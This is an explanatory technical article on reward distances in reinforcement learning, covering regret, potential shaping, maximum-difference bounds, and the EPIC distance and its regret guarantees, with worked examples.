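# Reward distances as guarantees on policy regret in reinforcement learning

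## Rewards, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function assigns a number to each step the agent can take. In a game, this number can come from the score. For many practical tasks, nobody knows how to write the function down, so engineers often learn it from data. Even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images usually requires a learned reward, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues noted in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations of the task, and preference-based methods infer it from people's choices between recorded attempts.

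A learned reward rarely matches the intended one exactly. A reward distance measures how different two reward functions are. The hope is that if the learned reward is close to the true one, a policy trained on the learned reward should do almost as well as possible under the true one, perhaps even in untested environments. Whether this can be proved depends on what "close" and "almost as well as possible" mean, and on which environments are included.

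### Return as a dot product

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution μ0 over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Reward attaches to a transition, that is, to a triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected value of

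R(s0, a0, s1) + γ R(s1, a1, s2) + γ² R(s2, a2, s3) + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

Here, "environment" means only τ and μ0. States, actions, γ and the reward function stay the same across environments, so one learned reward can be evaluated in several of them. R1 is the true reward, R2 is the reward that training optimises in its place, and J1 and J2 are the corresponding returns.

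Return splits into two parts. For a policy π in a given environment, the occupancy measure η(π) is a long vector with one entry per transition: the expected number of times π makes that transition, where a visit at time t counts γ^t. List the rewards of all transitions in a vector of the same length, and

J(π) = η(π) · R.

Each transition contributes its reward times its discounted count to the policy's expected return. Writing the return this way is useful because the occupancy measure depends only on the environment and the policy, while the reward vector depends on neither. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting geometry. With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward is a linear function on it. Changing the environment changes the polytope but not the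 reward vectors.

### Two versions of regret

Regret is the true return lost by using policy π2 instead of π1: J1(π1) − J1(π2). Researchers choose which two policies to compare in two ways.

Gleave and colleagues compare the two optimal policies, where π1 maximises J1 and π2 maximises J2. Skalse and colleagues allow any pair with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), so that someone looking only at R2 would accept the move from π1 to π2. This wider definition includes the optimal pair as a special case, which makes it a much stricter test of a reward. It is arguably the right test for training real systems, because training rarely ends at an optimum. Training moves the agent from one policy to another with a higher return under R2, and we want to know how far the return under R1 can fall as a result.

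The absolute size of regret means little, because multiplying R1 by ten also multiplies the regret by ten without changing the task. Skalse and colleagues therefore scale regret by max J1 − min J1, the gap between the best and worst returns that R1 allows in that environment. A relative regret of 0.01 means a loss of one per cent of that gap, and a relative regret of 1 means a fall from the best possible policy to the worst. If every policy earns the same return, the gap and the regret are both zero, so the bound includes the gap as a factor on its right-hand side instead of dividing by it.

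### Why compare rewards and not trained policies

The obvious way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and researchers have relied on it since the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. It takes a lot of compute, because every check needs a training run. When the policy turns out badly, its behaviour alone also doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or training failed to optimise a good reward.

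Good behaviour in testing doesn't prove that the learned reward is correct either. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, but the agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. In testing, the agent goes to A, as the user wants. At deployment, A becomes unreachable, and the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

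An invented example shows how the two definitions of regret treat this case. Suppose the agent chooses once among three actions, which lead to A, B and C. The true reward R1 is 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, while the learned reward R2 is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C. As long as A is reachable, the same policy is optimal under both rewards, so the regret between the optimal policies is zero. Under the wider definition, regret is at least 0.6, because going to C has a higher return than going to B under R2 but a return 0.6 lower under R1. Mixed policies increase the regret further. A policy that goes to A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to B has the same return as going to C under R2, 0.6, but under R1 it returns 0.84 and going to C returns 0. The relative regret therefore reaches 0.84 in an environment where the rollout test finds no error. If the action that led to A now leads to B,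 the policy that is optimal under R2 goes to C and has a return of 0 under R1, when 0.6 was available. Relative regret is then 1 even between the two optimal policies.

Some checks take less computation because they involve no training. One can score the learned reward on held-out data, but a good score only covers the distribution the data came from. Optimising the reward shifts that distribution, so the agent ends up making transitions that the test data may hardly contain. One can also compute the L2 distance, which is the length of the difference between the two reward vectors. Skalse and colleagues reject this option in a footnote, because the L2 distance can be very large between rewards that rank all policies identically and very small between rewards that rank them in opposite order. R and 1000·R are an example of the first problem, and εR and −εR, for a tiny ε, are an example of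 the second (unless R ranks all policies equally). A better distance requires knowing exactly which differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour.

### Rewards that rank every policy the same way

The policy ordering of a reward in an environment is the ranking of all policies by their return. Rewards R1 and R2 have the same ordering if, for every pair of policies π and π′, J1(π) > J1(π′) exactly when J2(π) > J2(π′). Optimising R2 instead of R1 then causes no loss under R1, because a policy that does at least as well as another under R2 also does at least as well under R1.

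A sensible distance should be zero for such a pair, even though the two functions may look quite different. This requires a pseudometric, because an ordinary metric is zero only between an object and itself. A pseudometric keeps the other rules of a metric: it is never negative, it is zero from any object to itself, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Gleave and colleagues describe a practical use of the triangle inequality for cases where querying the true reward takes a lot of resources. One can build a stand-in within distance ε of the true reward once, measure the distance from each learned reward to the stand-in, and add ε to get an upper bound on the distance to the true reward.

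Three operations leave the policy ordering alone.

One of them is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where Φ is any function of the states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which asked which bonus rewards can be added to guide an agent during training and still leave the optimal policies unchanged. After discounting, the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s1), and this continues until only −Φ(s0) remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, whatever the transition function. Adding a constant c to all rewards is one instance, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment,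 any other change except positive scaling can make the agent's policy suboptimal. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not have this form.

Positive linear scaling multiplies the reward by a constant c > 0. This multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies does not change.

S′-redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state s′ but keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same under τ, so every policy's expected return stays the same. It can assign any reward to a transition that has probability zero. Suppose an action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching s1 and 0 for reaching s2 then has the same expected value as the reverse. Unlike shaping and scaling, S′-redistribution depends on the particular τ. In a new environment where the same action always leads to s1, the first reward function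 gives 1 and the second gives 0.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable. It proves that two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping (with the environment's γ), S′-redistribution (with its τ) and positive linear scaling turns one into the other.

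It is easy to show that the three operations preserve the ordering. The harder half of the proof is to show that any two rewards with the same ordering are related by these operations. If J1 and J2 rank policies alike, then one is an increasing function of the other. Because both are linear in the occupancy measure, that function must be a straight line, J1 = aJ2 + b with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and a suitable potential accounts for b. It remains to show, by counting dimensions, that two rewards with identical returns for every policy differ only by redistribution and shaping. Averaging a reward over next states gives a vector with |S||A| entries, one per state and action. The occupancy measures, summed over next states, span |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 dimensions. That leaves |S| − 1 independent directions in which the averaged reward can change without changing any return. Potentials with an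 average of zero over the starting states supply exactly |S| − 1 independent directions, so shaping accounts for all of them.

The theorem matters for reward learning because data often cannot determine a reward more precisely than this. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) considers a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. The demonstrator's policy determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. An algorithm that models such a demonstrator correctly will therefore learn a reward with the right policy ordering in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

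Two rewards that order policies the same way in one environment may order them differently in another. Skalse and Abate point out that a shared ordering survives any change of the starting distribution, but a change of the transition function τ can destroy it, since a redistribution of reward that averaged out under the old τ need not average out under the new one. Shaping and scaling preserve the ordering in every environment because neither refers to τ, but the class of rewards that agree in every environment is slightly larger than these two operations produce. Suppose R1 gives 1 for taking action a1 in state s1 and staying there, and 0.5 for taking a1 in s1 and landing in s2. Suppose R2 gives 0.5 and 1 for the same two transitions, and both give 0 for all others. Under any τ, both returns are positive multiples of how often the policy takes a1 in s1 (or zero for all policies, if a1 leads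 to neither state). R1 and R2 therefore always order policies the same way, although no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other.

### The question in precise form

Is there one distance d and one constant U such that

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2)

for every pair of rewards, in every environment, and for every two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1)?

The answer is trivially yes. Relative regret never exceeds 1, so a distance that equals 1 between any two different rewards satisfies the inequality with U = 1. But a useful distance must also be small when optimising R2 does little harm. For a given environment, Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it bounds worst-case relative regret from above, as in the inequality, and complete if some constant multiple of it bounds worst-case relative regret from below.

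The two best-known proposals differ in how much of the environment they take into account. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance ignores shaping and scale and does not use τ, while the STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues are computed for one environment at a time. It is still an open question whether any useful distance can have a single constant that holds across all environments. If not, one has to let the constant vary with the environment, recompute the distance for each transition function, or restrict the environments for which the guarantee holds.

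## The bound that holds in every environment

Whether one constant can work in every environment is a hard question for relative regret. For regret in plain units of return it has a short answer, and the distance involved is the crudest one available: the largest difference between the two rewards on any transition, written L∞(R1, R2). If this difference is at most ε, then in every environment, and for any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

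J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The proof takes two steps, which Skalse and colleagues state as lemmas on the way to their own bounds.

### From reward error to regret

Start with a single policy π and compare its returns under R1 and R2. The policy and the environment are the same in both cases, so both expectations run over the same trajectories. The gap J1(π) − J2(π) is therefore the expected discounted sum of the differences R1 − R2 along a trajectory. Positive and negative differences may cancel, but in the worst case they all have the same sign. Each is at most ε in size, and a difference at time t counts γ^t, so

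|J1(π) − J2(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The bound doesn't depend on the environment because the entries of the occupancy measure are never negative and always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The total is fixed because the agent makes exactly one transition per step. The transition function and the starting distribution affect only how this total divides among the transitions.

The next step compares two policies. Write U for ε/(1 − γ). Then

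J1(π1) ≤ J2(π1) + U ≤ J2(π2) + U ≤ J1(π2) + 2U.

The outer inequalities apply the single-policy result to π1 and to π2, and the middle one is the condition J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1), which allows the two returns to be equal. The factor 2 appears because the return under R2 can be too low by up to U for π1 and too high by up to U for π2. Skalse and colleagues give a slightly longer proof. They set aside the case where π2 does better than π1 under R1, since there is no loss to bound. Otherwise, they split the regret into J1(π1) − J2(π2) and J2(π2) − J1(π2) and show that each part is at most U.

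Neither step assumes that a policy is optimal, so the bound also covers a training run that stops halfway.

The same chain of inequalities gives a slightly tighter bound than the formula. Regret is at most (η(π1) − η(π2)) · (R1 − R2). Both occupancy measures have the same total, so any constant part of R1 − R2 cancels and the bound depends only on the spread of the differences. If R1 − R2 lies between −0.01 and 0.03 on every transition, the regret is at most 0.04/(1 − γ), while the formula with ε = 0.03 gives 0.06/(1 − γ).

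### An older argument about value functions

The idea predates the work on reward distances. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in a value function could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. The optimal value function V* gives the expected return of an agent that acts optimally starting from each state. An agent that has V* only needs to look one step ahead and act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest immediate payoff plus discounted value of the next state. In large problems a table of all the values is impractical, so the agent has to use an approximation of V*.

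Singh and Yee proved that if an approximate value function is within ε of V* at every state, its greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) from any starting state. They credited the result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and tightened his bound by a factor of γ.

The proof starts from the state where the greedy policy's loss, L, is largest. According to the approximation, the greedy action there is at least as good as the optimal one. The approximation may overstate the value of what follows the greedy action by up to ε and understate the value of what follows the optimal action by up to ε. Both errors are one step in the future and so are discounted by γ, which means that choosing the greedy action loses at most 2γε. From the next state on, the agent loses at most L, also discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

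A corollary also allows an error of up to α in the payoffs, and the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). With exact values (ε = 0) this is 2α/(1 − γ), the same expression as the reward bound, but it applies to an agent with correct long-run values and wrong immediate payoffs. An agent that optimises a learned reward also derives its long-run values from that reward, so these can be off by up to α/(1 − γ). Putting this error into the corollary gives 2α/(1 − γ)², which is ten times weaker than the reward bound at γ = 0.9. Comparing whole returns, as Skalse and colleagues do, avoids the extra factor. Gleave and colleagues, who cite Singh and Yee for the argument, also compare whole returns, but only for optimal policies and with an average error instead of the maximum.

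### Why the bound is tight

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, a and b, so the agent faces the same choice at every step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The true reward R1 is 0.2 for a and 0 for b. The learned reward R2 is 0.1 for a and 0.101 for b.

The largest error is 0.101, so the bound is 2 × 0.101 × 10 = 2.02. Under R2, the only optimal policy is to choose b every time, which returns 1.01, while always choosing a returns 1. Under R1, always choosing a returns 2 and always choosing b returns 0, so the regret is 2. The gap between the regret and the bound shrinks toward zero as the 0.001 bonus on action b does. The same construction works for any ε and any γ if a and b earn 2ε and 0 under R1, and ε and just over ε under R2. So no constant smaller than 2/(1 − γ) is valid in every environment.

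The agent loses 0.2 at each step, about twice the error. Singh and Yee also interpret their bound as a loss per time step of about twice the approximation error. The regret gets this large only because the agent makes the bad choice at every step. If the choice came up once, at the start, and the agent then moved to a state where both rewards are zero, the regret would be 0.2. The bound would still be about 2, because it has to be large enough for the worst environment.

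### What the guarantee costs

One cost is the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Bound on regret if ε = 0.01 | Largest ε that guarantees a regret of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.0005 |

How much this growth matters depends on how often the agent can earn the true reward. If it can earn up to 1 at every step, the largest possible return is also 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is 2ε times that return whatever the horizon. Many tasks don't offer reward at every step. If the agent earns 1 only once, on completing the task, it can never lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below the value in the last column. At γ = 0.999, the learned reward has to be accurate to within 1/2,000 on every transition before the bound rules out complete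 failure.

Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss in discounted return may still be far from succeeding. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal after fifty steps adds only about 0.005 to the return, so a policy that never reaches the goal has a regret of about 0.005. This is one reason to also look at relative regret, which can be large even in environments where returns differ little between policies.

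The other drawback is that ε is a maximum over all |S|²|A| transitions. The small random environments in Skalse and colleagues' experiments have 32 states and 4 actions, which makes 4,096 transitions, and a single badly wrong entry sets ε for the whole reward function. Many of these transitions may be impossible in the environment where engineers train and test the agent. A guarantee for that environment alone could ignore the impossible transitions, since no policy can produce them, but a guarantee for every environment has to include them because another transition function may make them common.

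Testing a sample of transitions can only show that ε is at least as large as the biggest difference found. If one transition in 10,000 is badly wrong, 10,000 independent random checks have about a 37 per cent chance of missing every such transition. Training is much more likely than random checking to reach these errors, because it favours transitions with a high R2, and some have a high R2 only by mistake.

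Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to have this kind of flaw. In their maze task, a simulated point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one state that random exploration rarely reaches, where it is higher than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The maximum difference between the two rewards would have revealed the problem, but only if someone had compared them near that state.

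A continuous environment has infinitely many transitions, so a finite number of checks is useful only if the rewards are smooth. Gleave and colleagues assume that each reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between transitions, so the difference R1 − R2 changes by at most 2L per unit. If every transition lies within distance r of a checked one, ε is at most the largest difference found plus 2Lr. This works in principle but requires far too many checks. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm on which Skalse and colleagues tested their distance, a state consists of 11 numbers and an action of 2, so a transition, which includes the states before and after the action, has 24. A grid with ten values for each number has 10²⁴ points to check.

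Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can directly compute ε, the error in an estimated value function, because it depends on the unknown V*. But one more round of dynamic programming, the method that updates each state's value from the values of its successors, can bound it. If no value changes by more than δ in that round, ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). This works because V* satisfies an equation that a program can check. A learned reward R2 satisfies no such equation, so bounding its distance from the true reward R1 requires information about R1.

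### Why raw differences measure similarity badly

Even if ε is known exactly, it is a poor measure of how similar two rewards are, because the maximum difference has the same faults as the L2 distance. The earlier environment with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9 shows how large these faults can get when R is 1 for action a and 0 for action b.

Using 100R in place of R causes no regret. But the two rewards differ by 99 on action a, so the bound on regret is 1,980, although no policy can lose more than 10 under R. The rewards R1 = 0.001R and R2 = −0.001R differ by at most 0.002, so their bound is 0.04. That bound is correct, since the policy that is optimal under R2 always chooses b and so loses 0.01 under R1. But this loss is the entire gap between the best and worst policies under R1. By raw distance, R and 100R are almost 50,000 times farther apart than R1 and R2, which rank policies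 in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues show that with finitely many transitions, the bound carries over to any norm with a suitable constant. For the L2 distance, the constant can stay the same, because a vector's length is never smaller than its largest entry in absolute value. But switching norms solves neither problem, because under every norm, multiplying a reward by c multiplies its size by |c|.

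Potential shaping causes the same problem as scaling. A potential of 50 at one state and 0 elsewhere changes the reward for leaving that state by 50 but does not change the policy ordering.

Transforming R2 before measuring ε partly fixes this. Shaping and positive scaling do not change the policy ordering, so we can replace R2 with a·R2 + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any a > 0 and any Φ. The bound then holds with the smallest ε that any such choice achieves. For R and 100R, which order policies identically, a = 0.01 and Φ = 0 give ε = 0. The resulting guarantee is strictly better and still covers every environment.

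The one-sided minimum, which rescales only R2, is still a poor measure of similarity. Multiplying R1 by ten multiplies the result by ten, and Gleave and colleagues reject the measure for this reason. The opposed pair also remains close, because a·R2 comes within about 0.001 of R1 as a shrinks towards zero. Rescaling both rewards is worse, because multiplying any reward by a small enough number brings it arbitrarily close to zero. The smallest distance over all rescalings of both is therefore zero for every pair, including pairs with opposite orderings. A useful distance has to bring both rewards to a common size before comparing them.

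## A distance that ignores shaping and scale

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) compares two rewards in two steps. The first, canonicalisation, replaces each reward with one fixed representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping. The second measures how strongly the two representatives correlate, which doesn't depend on their scale. Both steps use explicit formulas, so EPIC doesn't need to search over potentials and scaling factors for the closest match.

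### Removing the shaping

Choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be two independent draws from the first and A a draw from the second. Gleave and colleagues define the canonically shaped version of a reward R as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let m(s) be the average of R(s, A, S′), that is, the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random. Let M be the average of m over all states. Then

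C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

The terms γm(s′) − m(s) are potential shaping, with m as the potential. The constant −γM is also shaping, as every constant is. C(R) therefore orders policies exactly as R does in every environment.

Each term removes one part of any shaping in R. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes m(s) by γF − Φ(s), where F is the average of Φ over the state distribution. Subtracting m(s) therefore cancels the −Φ(s), and adding γm(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′). This leaves the constant γ²F − γF, which the last term, −γM, cancels. So the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same canonical version for any Φ.

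The last cancellation works because S and S′ have the same distribution. If they don't, a remainder of γ(E[Φ(S)] − E[Φ(S′)]) is left, as Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. This remainder is the same for every transition, and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the remainder alone would not affect the distance. But when the rewards of many transitions are missing from the data, the average m(s) covers different next states for different s, and the error varies from state to state. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that unsampled transitions distort EPIC in this way.

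The formula does not use the transition function τ. The next state S′ comes from the chosen state distribution, regardless of s and A, so the averages include rewards for transitions that no action in the training environment can produce. Gleave and colleagues chose this because they wanted a distance that also applies in other environments.

### A small example

An example with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a and b, has eight transitions. Let γ = 0.9, and let the distributions over states and actions be uniform. The reward x is 1 for taking a in s1 and landing in s2, and 0 for every other transition.

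Four of the eight transitions leave s1, and one of them has reward 1, so m(s1) = 0.25. Every transition out of s2 has reward 0, so m(s2) = 0. The overall average M is 0.125, and γM is 0.1125. The transition with reward 1 has canonical value 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.25 − 0.1125 = 0.6375.

Shaping with Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 10 adds 9 to the reward for every move from s1 to s2, subtracts 10 for every move back, and subtracts 1 for staying in s2.

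| Transition | x | Canonical value of x | x with shaping | Canonical value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, a, s1 | 0 | −0.1375 | 0 | −0.1375 |
| s1, a, s2 | 1 | 0.6375 | 10 | 0.6375 |
| s1, b, s1 | 0 | −0.1375 | 0 | −0.1375 |
| s1, b, s2 | 0 | −0.3625 | 9 | −0.3625 |
| s2, a, s1 | 0 | 0.1125 | −10 | 0.1125 |
| s2, a, s2 | 0 | −0.1125 | −1 | −0.1125 |
| s2, b, s1 | 0 | 0.1125 | −10 | 0.1125 |
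| s2, b, s2 | 0 | −0.1125 | −1 | −0.1125 |

The shaped reward looks very different from x. It rewards b almost as much as a for moving from s1 to s2, and it has large penalties that x lacks. Its averages are also very different, with m(s1) now 4.75, m(s2) −5.5 and M −0.375. The second row gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.75 + 0.3375 = 0.6375, as before, and the other seven values are also unchanged.

The eight canonical values add up to zero. A canonicalised reward always averages to zero over independent draws from the state and action distributions used to canonicalise it, and the second step of EPIC relies on this.

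In the example, reward x differs from the zero reward on only one transition, yet all eight of its canonical values are nonzero. Gleave and colleagues prove that changing the reward of one transition (s, a, s′) by λ changes the shaping that C applies by at most λ(1 + γp(s)) · p(a) · p(s′), where p is the probability under the chosen distributions and λ is positive. Here the bound is 1.45 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3625, exactly the amount by which C lowers the rewards of the two moves from s1 to s2. With more states and actions, each probability is smaller, so a single wrong entry has less influence.

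### Removing the scale

EPIC compares the canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, which the user chooses. Under this distribution, C(R1) and C(R2) are two random variables, and ρ is their Pearson correlation: their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The EPIC distance is

D(R1, R2) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards correlate perfectly, 1 when one is a negative multiple of the other, and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. Multiplying either reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change ρ. The distance is undefined for a reward that consists only of shaping, because its canonical version is zero everywhere and computing ρ would require dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

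This fixes the failures of raw differences described earlier. R and 100R now have distance 0, and the opposed rewards 0.001R and −0.001R have distance 1.

The square root makes the distance obey the triangle inequality, which can fail without it. For example, three canonical rewards can be drawn as arrows in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, so that the correlation ρ of two rewards is the cosine of the angle between them. Then 1 − ρ is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than 0.29 + 0.29. With the square root, the distance is the sine of half the angle, so the outer pair is 0.71 apart, which is less than the sum of the two neighbouring distances (0.77).

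The arrows also suggest another way to write the distance. Let ‖R‖₂ be the root mean square of R under the coverage distribution: square the rewards, average them, and take the square root. If the canonical rewards average to zero under that distribution, then

D(R1, R2) = ½ ‖ C(R1)/‖C(R1)‖₂ − C(R2)/‖C(R2)‖₂ ‖₂.

EPIC scales both canonical rewards to length 1 and takes half the ordinary distance between them. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the EPIC distance is at most 1. Gleave and colleagues call a canonical reward scaled to length 1 a standardised reward, and their regret bound uses this form.

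For x, the mean square of the eight canonical values is 0.0783, so the length of C(x) is 0.28. Suppose a learned reward also assigns 1 to (s1, a, s2) but wrongly assigns 0.5 to (s1, b, s2). Its canonical version has a correlation of 0.87 with that of x, and the distance is 0.26. If the learned reward instead assigns 1 to b and 0 to a, the correlation falls to −0.60 and the distance rises to 0.89.

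### What EPIC finds in a gridworld

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the distance with hand-written rewards for a three-by-three grid. One of these rewards, Dense, is a rescaled and shaped version of another, Sparse, so their EPIC distance is exactly 0 even though they look dissimilar.

Another pair of rewards, Path and Cliff, shows why comparing trained policies can mislead. When the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training on either one gives the same behaviour. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If the floor is slippery and the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction, the optimal policies differ. The policy for Path stays on the middle row, while the policy for Cliff takes the top row and incurs a penalty of 1 to avoid a possible penalty of 4 for slipping off the middle row.

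EPIC gives this pair a nonzero distance without any information about slipperiness, because it compares the rewards of moves that a careful agent on a dry floor would never make. But we can't tell from that distance, 0.27, whether a particular floor is slippery enough to make the two policies differ.

In continuous tasks, computing C(R) exactly is impossible, so Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from samples. They use one batch of states and actions for the averages and compute the correlation on a separate batch of transitions drawn from the coverage distribution. They tested this estimate in PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. For pairs of sparse and dense rewards that are equivalent by construction, the estimated distance was below 0.001.

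Two simpler distances did much worse on such pairs. The first is based on the correlation between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. It was 0.56 for an equivalent pair, because PointMass has random starting states and shaping adds −Φ(s0) to the return of each episode. The second uses gradient descent to find the closest equivalent reward, then divides the distance to that reward by the distance to the zero reward to remove the scale. It was 0.58 because gradient descent missed the exact match. Even when the search succeeds, this second distance isn't always symmetric, so the distance from R1 to R2 can differ from the distance from R2 to R1.

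### The regret bound

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Let π1 be an optimal policy under R1 and π2 an optimal policy under R2. Then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16K · ‖R1‖₂ · D(R1, R2)/(1 − γ).

The constant K must be large enough that, at every time step t, neither π1 nor π2 makes any transition with probability more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If either policy can make a transition that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, no finite K exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

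The proof has three parts.

The first part uses the EPIC distance D to bound the average difference between the two standardised rewards. Their root mean square difference is 2D, by the second form of the distance. The average absolute difference can't be larger than the root mean square, because the variance of the absolute difference can't be negative. So the standardised rewards differ by at most 2D on average.

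The second part bounds regret under the standardised rewards. The argument is almost the same as for the maximum difference, and only the bound for a single policy changes. At time t, the expected difference is the sum over all transitions of the reward difference times the probability that the policy makes that transition. Each of these probabilities is at most K times the coverage probability, so the sum is at most K times the average difference, and therefore at most 2KD. Adding up the discounted steps gives 2KD/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies doubles this as before, so regret under the standardised R1 is at most 4KD/(1 − γ).

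The third part returns to the original scale. The standardised reward is C(R1) divided by its length ‖C(R1)‖₂. Shaping does not change regret, so the regret under R1 is the standardised regret times ‖C(R1)‖₂. The definition of C has four terms, each of length at most ‖R1‖₂, so Gleave and colleagues bound ‖C(R1)‖₂ by 4‖R1‖₂. Multiplying 4KD/(1 − γ) by 4‖R1‖₂ gives the theorem.

This last step is looser than necessary. For x, ‖x‖₂ is 0.354, so the estimate 4‖x‖₂ is 1.41, five times the true length of 0.28. A better general estimate comes from splitting R1 into its mean, a part that depends only on s, a part that depends only on s′, and a remainder uncorrelated with the other parts. Canonicalisation removes the mean and leaves the remainder unchanged. It also replaces the part that depends on s with γ times the same function of s′, and adds this to the existing s′ part. The length can therefore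 grow by a factor of at most √(1 + γ²), which is less than 1.42, so 5.7 can replace the 16 in the theorem.

People also compute EPIC in ways the proof doesn't cover. The first part of the proof requires the canonical rewards to average to zero under the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues note that the second form of the distance holds only if the coverage distribution matches the one used in the canonicalisation, which the original paper leaves somewhat ambiguous. A match requires drawing s, a and s′ independently. The distributions don't match in the gridworld above, where the next state depends on the state and the action, or for transitions recorded from a moving agent.

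Subtracting the mean from each canonical reward and dividing by the standard deviation closes the gap, though the resulting bound is slightly weaker. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the ordering of policies, and the distance is again half the difference between two vectors of length 1, so the first two parts of the proof still hold. In the third part, the constant 16 still suffices, but the largest absolute value of R1 over all transitions must replace ‖R1‖₂, because an average over the coverage distribution no longer bounds the averages inside C.

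The theorem compares only optimal policies, but the second part of its proof doesn't require optimality. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). They prove that regret is at most U times D times the L2 norm of R1, where the same constant U works for all rewards, transition functions and starting distributions. A single U is possible because a coverage distribution that gives every transition positive probability keeps K finite in every environment. With uniform coverage, K is at most |S|²|A|, the number of transitions.

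EPIC's guarantee thus holds across environments, but it bounds regret in proportion to the size of R1 rather than the range of returns an environment allows, so it does not guarantee small relative regret.

### Continuous states and actions

In a continuous environment, the constant K can be infinite even when the coverage distribution is spread over the whole space. For example, an optimal policy may follow a single line across a plane. A coverage distribution spread over the plane gives that line probability zero, so changing the rewards on the line could cause any amount of regret without changing the EPIC distance.

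Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the rewards are bounded and smooth in the earlier sense, with a Lipschitz constant L that limits how fast they can change. Two rewards that nearly agree on average in a region can then differ only moderately at any point in it.

They also need a measure of how far the policy strays from the covered transitions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem uses a relaxed version, W_α, which lets each point of the coverage distribution receive up to α times its own probability, for some α ≥ 1. With B(t) as the larger of the two values of W_α for the optimal policies at time t, the bound is

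J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16‖R1‖₂ · [αD/(1 − γ) + L · (B(0) + γB(1) + γ²B(2) + …)].

The number α plays the role of K. If the coverage distribution covers both policies within a factor α, no probability has to move, every B(t) is zero, and the bound has the same form as in the finite case. A smaller α shrinks the first term but requires more probability to move, so the best α balances these two effects.

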